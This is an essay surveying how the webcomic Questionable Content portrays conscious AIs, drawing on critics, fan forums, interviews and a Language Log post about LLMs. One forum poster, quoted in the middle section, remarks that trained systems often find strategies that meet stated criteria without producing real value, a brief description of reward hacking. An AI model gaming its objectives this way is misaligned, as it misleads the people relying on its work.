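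Perhaps a comedy about friends in a coffee shop doesn't need to explain why its supercomputers are nice, any more than it needs to explain how its baristas afford the rent. Digital Strips' *I, for one, welcome our new robot overlords* (2017) observes that AI in webcomics generally leans on the "fiction" half of science fiction. In a Penny Arcade forum thread, *How do they feel operating robotic arms for car factories?*, one reader complained that the setting falls apart when anyone thinks about it critically. Another replied that *Calvin and Hobbes*, the newspaper strip about a boy and his toy tiger, becomes horribly depressing when read the same way.

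That reply works for the dolphins and the postponed war. It works less well for Spookybot, because Jacques raises the question himself when this nearly all-powerful character confesses that ethics seems pointless to them. The first reader had a similar complaint about the civil-rights storylines, saying they stopped the comic from being a light comedy and raised more questions than they answered. For Spookybot, at least, Jacques partly answers the question by giving them one principle and a few friends whose good opinion matters to them. But Spookybot met those friends by luck, and had been moving through the world's networks for some time before Roko was there to tell them no.

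## What has Jacques said about real AI, and how have critics and readers judged the comic?

Jacques has been writing conscious AIs for more than twenty years, but he seems to have said very little about the real systems that arrived in the 2020s. A search found no interview, author's note or essay in which he discusses chatbots, AI-made art or generative AI in general, meaning systems that produce text or images after training on large collections of human work. His home page had no notice about AI in early September 2026. He may well have commented on social media or his personal site, where a passing remark would be easy to miss. He makes his living from his drawings, so he has an obvious stake in whether companies may train on artists' work without asking, but inferring his opinion from that would only be a guess.

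Jacques has said more about the robots in the comic. In *Jeph Jacques Talks Mental Health, Sexuality, and Trans Characters in Questionable Content*, a December 2014 interview for The Mary Sue, Marcy Cook asked him what held such different characters together. He said acceptance was one of his major themes, then mentioned the robots, "whose literal purpose is to help out 'their people.'" He was talking about characters in a story, eight years before ChatGPT. His description fits Momo fairly well but doesn't fit Bubbles, a former combat robot who first appeared about 150 strips after the interview.

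In about 2025, Corbin, a commenter on the discussion site Lemmy, linked to a strip and a Tumblr post from 2011. According to Corbin, Jeph Jacques had hoped that all the talk of AI safety, trustworthiness and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) would lead humans to feel empathy. This is a paraphrase, and the vocabulary may be Corbin's. The idea fits the direction of the comic at the time, since Momo moved to a human-sized body around then. But in 2011 Jacques could only have been thinking of AIs that didn't exist yet.

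### The language-model strip

One strip from early June 2026 discusses large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. The linguist Mark Liberman (2026) reprinted it on 8 June in *LLMs, cats, and fig trees*, a post on the blog Language Log. Counting back one strip per weekday from September puts it at about number 5,846. Liberman's only comment is that it "follows Yann LeCun", with a link to a video clip.

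LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued for years that even the largest LLMs lack things that a house cat has. A cat remembers what happened to it, plans a jump and knows roughly how objects behave from watching and handling them. An LLM learns mainly from text, and people don't write down most of what a cat knows. LeCun accepts that LLMs can do plenty that no cat can, but he thinks text alone does not supply this kind of understanding.

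A commenter under Liberman's post disagreed with LeCun, saying the number of synapses mattered less than whether a system learns from the real world, as cats do, or from the internet, as LLMs do. LeCun has made much the same point himself. Another commenter observed that these models can be trained on material other than text, which weakens the contrast. Most of the others argued about what to call these systems, and one proposed "robot interlocutor".

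Liberman does not identify the speaker or explain the fig trees, so his post leaves open whether the characters regard LLMs as primitive relatives of Momo and Pintsize or as something else. The comic's earlier account of its AIs suggests that they differ from LLMs. In strip 3,376 an AI's mind builds and organises itself. Most of the AIs in the cast also have bodies, remember things for a long time and make plans, so by LeCun's standard they have what a cat has.

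Even a character who flatly dismissed LLMs would not be speaking for Jacques. The comic's characters, including the AIs, can be wrong about AI, as Bubbles was about networks.

Some readers had distinguished the characters from real systems well before that strip. AlliedToasters, the data scientist who suggested in 2018 that the AIs' personalities come from random starting numbers, first granted that the "real thing" did not resemble the characters at all. Another poster in the same field added that a trained system often finds a strategy that meets the stated criteria "without actually producing value". This poster thought Roko's passion for bread might be a similar accident, an unexpected side effect of learning how criminals regret missed opportunities.

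A third poster, a self-described layman, used the example of software that filters pornography out of search results. It starts with random guesses, adjusts them using a huge number of labelled images, and ends up doing the job well in a way nobody can fully explain. In 2018 such software was perhaps the closest real counterpart to Pintsize. The poster also suggested that if designers had originally built the comic's AIs to simulate human intelligence, every conversation with a human would be training data. That is closer to how chatbots learn than to anything in strip 3,376. These few posters enjoy such questions, and their views don't show what the comic's readers in general believe.

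### A very soft Singularity

Readers may not immediately recognize *Questionable Content* as science fiction. When ComicsAlliance's reviewer recommended it to a friend as a science fiction webcomic, the friend gave the reviewer a funny look. "No, really," the reviewer replied, "Questionable Content takes place after the Singularity." The reviewer also compared the comic to a soap opera, to be read for thirty seconds five nights a week, and mentioned another friend who had read several months of strips and found that remarkably little had happened.

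Other reviewers also place the story after the Singularity but play down its effects. Skiffy and Fanty's reviewer calls it "fairly low-key and very soft". Baldino describes the setting as "kitchen-sink science fiction", borrowing the name for British plays and films about cramped domestic life. Strictly speaking, a Singularity should change the world in ways nobody could predict, but most of what happens in Coffee of Doom is predictable. The reviewers seem to use the word only to mean the arrival of machines cleverer than people.

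Fanlore's *Questionable Content*, an entry in a fan-written encyclopedia, offers a way to reconcile the two halves by pointing to hints of major changes in the larger world that haven't yet reached this group of friends. The story gives this reading some support. Hannelore's father can propose a law on the care of AI bodies, and Spookybot can move billions of dollars through the banks, while Marten's daily life goes on much as before.

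The comic's awards and nominations also reflect its change of subject. From 2004 to 2008 it won six Web Cartoonists' Choice Awards, including the award for romantic comics three years running. In 2023 it was a finalist in the graphic novel category of the Aurora Awards, a Canadian prize for science fiction and fantasy. Skiffy and Fanty's reviewer had wanted the romance between Faye and Bubbles to get a nomination for a Hugo, one of the field's highest honours, but didn't expect it to. The story had built up over hundreds of strips without chapters, so voters had no single instalment to nominate.

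### Do the AIs have it good?

The anthropologist Rebecca Gibson has written the main scholarly discussion of the comic's AIs, a few pages in *Desire in the Age of Robots and AI* (2020). In *A Review of Rebecca Gibson’s Desire in the Age of Robots*, Barry describes the book's wider subject as the human wish for artificial companions and the reasons it so often turns into fetish. Elsewhere in the book, Gibson asks whether people who make sex robots are "creating a generation of enslaved, sentient, emotionally capable beings", but *Questionable Content* is one of her happier examples.

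Gibson finds that Jacques keeps conflict between humans and robots low, and that his characters "address people as people, regardless of their organo-metallic content". The AIs have choice and autonomy. They can want sex or companionship and be as unpleasant as anyone else. Those with jobs work to stay independent or to earn money for themselves. But she doesn't go as far as calling them equals, because they can't always afford the bodies they want and people make remarks about their personalities. She thinks the humans treat the AIs well on the whole.

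Skiffy and Fanty's reviewer saw the comic's AIs as a feared and oppressed minority, and SF Encyclopedia lists robot slavery among the deeper issues Jacques occasionally explores. These readings differ from Gibson's less than they seem to, because her description fits the group of friends, who mostly treat AIs as friends, while the darker readings fit institutions and employers. But Gibson's account of work is too rosy, since May worked for the companion service as a prisoner and Bubbles worked at the fighting ring under blackmail.

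Readers also differ on how much of the comic is about rights. Gary Whitehouse, in a review for Green Man Review, calls the civil and "human" rights of AIs a major sub-theme, and notes that more than one of them struggles with body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with how one's body looks. About ten years into the comic's run, a reader defending it on a gaming forum had said that Jacques touched on AI civil rights only now and then, and briefly. Both were probably right when they wrote, because the forum argument took place before Bubbles or Roko had appeared, while Whitehouse had read their stories.

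### A fictional minority

The critic Zoe Tunnell had been reading the comic for most of her adult life when she wrote *Questionable Content’s 17-year Journey From Edgy Shocks to Queer Comfort Food* (Women Write About Comics, 2020). She finds the first 500 or so strips painful, with their jokes about rape and their unlikeable cast. The comic begins to change in a nine-part story starting in strip 501, in which Faye describes her father's suicide. Tunnell thinks Jacques handled it clumsily but was at last trying to do more than offend. By the time Marten and Dora break up in strip 1,797, Jacques no longer goes for easy drama. Their friends support both of them, and Faye helps Dora find a therapist.

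Tunnell is a trans woman, and she credits Claire, who comes out to Marten in strip 2,323, with helping her recognise the transphobia she had absorbed. Claire was one of the first happy, healthy trans characters she had come across. Her experience gives some weight to Jacques's remark to Cook that his stories could help people by treating their problems in a positive light.

Tunnell discusses the AIs late in her history, as the newest evidence that the comic has grown up. She admires the scene in strip 3,837 in which Roko finally quits the police. Roko sits at her desk and replays a conversation in which she assured someone that she wasn't the kind of cop who would hold a grudge. She realises that she couldn't promise more than that, and she leaves.

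But Tunnell also has a serious objection to this story, which is that Roko is a robot, "a fictional minority", and the plot about policing leaves out the racial bias of real police forces. She finds Jacques's caution understandable, since he is a white man, but increasingly noticeable with such a diverse cast. She adds that his fondness for androids is one reason his characters of colour so often end up in supporting roles. Jacques had told Cook six years earlier that the comic didn't have enough people of colour, so the AIs may have taken up some of the space he could have used to fix this.

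A reader on the gaming forum asked why prejudice against robots had to stand for racism when it could just as well be about disability, and May's failing body later made that reading more plausible. Tunnell's point still holds, because Roko's story deals directly with the police, and in America that subject is hard to separate from race.

Few critics bluntly make the related complaint that the AIs are simply humans in coloured bodies, and those who note the similarity tend to praise it. A later readers' guide on ComicsAlliance admires the way the characters cope with everything that comes with being human, "even when the characters aren't actually human". The robots' artificial skin colours mark them as AIs at a glance, but in many scenes little else does. May's money troubles and Roko's misery in her new body would need only small changes to happen to a human. Spookybot, who can't help hearing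 footsteps in other flats, would be much harder to recast as human.

Complaints that the stakes are too low are easier to find. On the gaming forum, a reader objected that most characters in this post-Singularity society live banal lives, indistinguishable from those of middle-class Westerners, and that every new fact about the AIs seemed to contradict this. A defender of the comic replied that Jacques had never set out to write a big story about the Singularity, and that he had included a conversation about why nobody gets excited about it. This reply answers the charge of carelessness, but it wouldn't satisfy a reader who wanted a different comic.

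Readers in the same forum discussion raised a better question, which was why anyone would keep making such machines. One had been watching *Star Trek: Voyager*, in which a holographic doctor struggles for his rights, and imagined a manufacturer shipping 500 of these doctors and 450 of them quitting within six months to become opera singers. The manufacturer could make thousands more to keep the few who like medicine, which would put human opera singers out of work, or it could stop making conscious machines. The reader thought only the second option was both ethical and practical. Another agreed that a robot surgeon needs medical knowledge and the right appendages, and that an appreciation of opera is "less than pointless".

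ComicsAlliance's reviewer had a milder version of the same doubt and was not completely convinced by Jacques's reasons for robots to live as household companions. If Momo can leave Marigold whenever she likes, it is hard to see what Marigold originally paid for, or why a company would sell it.

### After chatbots

Corbin's comment, one of the few reassessments of the comic from the chatbot era, is bleak. Corbin argues that stories about robots have always been about getting labour from beings without rights, and notes that "robot" comes from a word that can mean a slave or an indentured worker. In Corbin's view, Jacques's hope for empathy has failed because society won't give up capitalism, so robots have to be capital. Corbin calls the result a "corporatized version of the plantation system", in which a few people control thousands of interchangeable robots and minimum-wage workers lose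 their bargaining power.

Corbin also says that current AI research cannot produce human minds, which is in tension with the plantation comparison. The comparison with slavery works only if the machines have minds, as Bubbles does. If they don't, the people with a grievance are the low-paid workers, and empathy for robots would do nothing for them. Corbin seems aware of this problem and sets the point about minds aside for the sake of argument.

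*Questionable Content* can reasonably be read as a counter-narrative to stories about hostile AI, but that is an inference, and no critic quoted here calls it one. Skiffy and Fanty's review comes closest, remarking that the comic's AI "generally likes us and wants to be friends". Jacques titled a strip *Skynet Is Bullshit*, but he did not tell Baldino or Cook that he was answering *The Terminator*.
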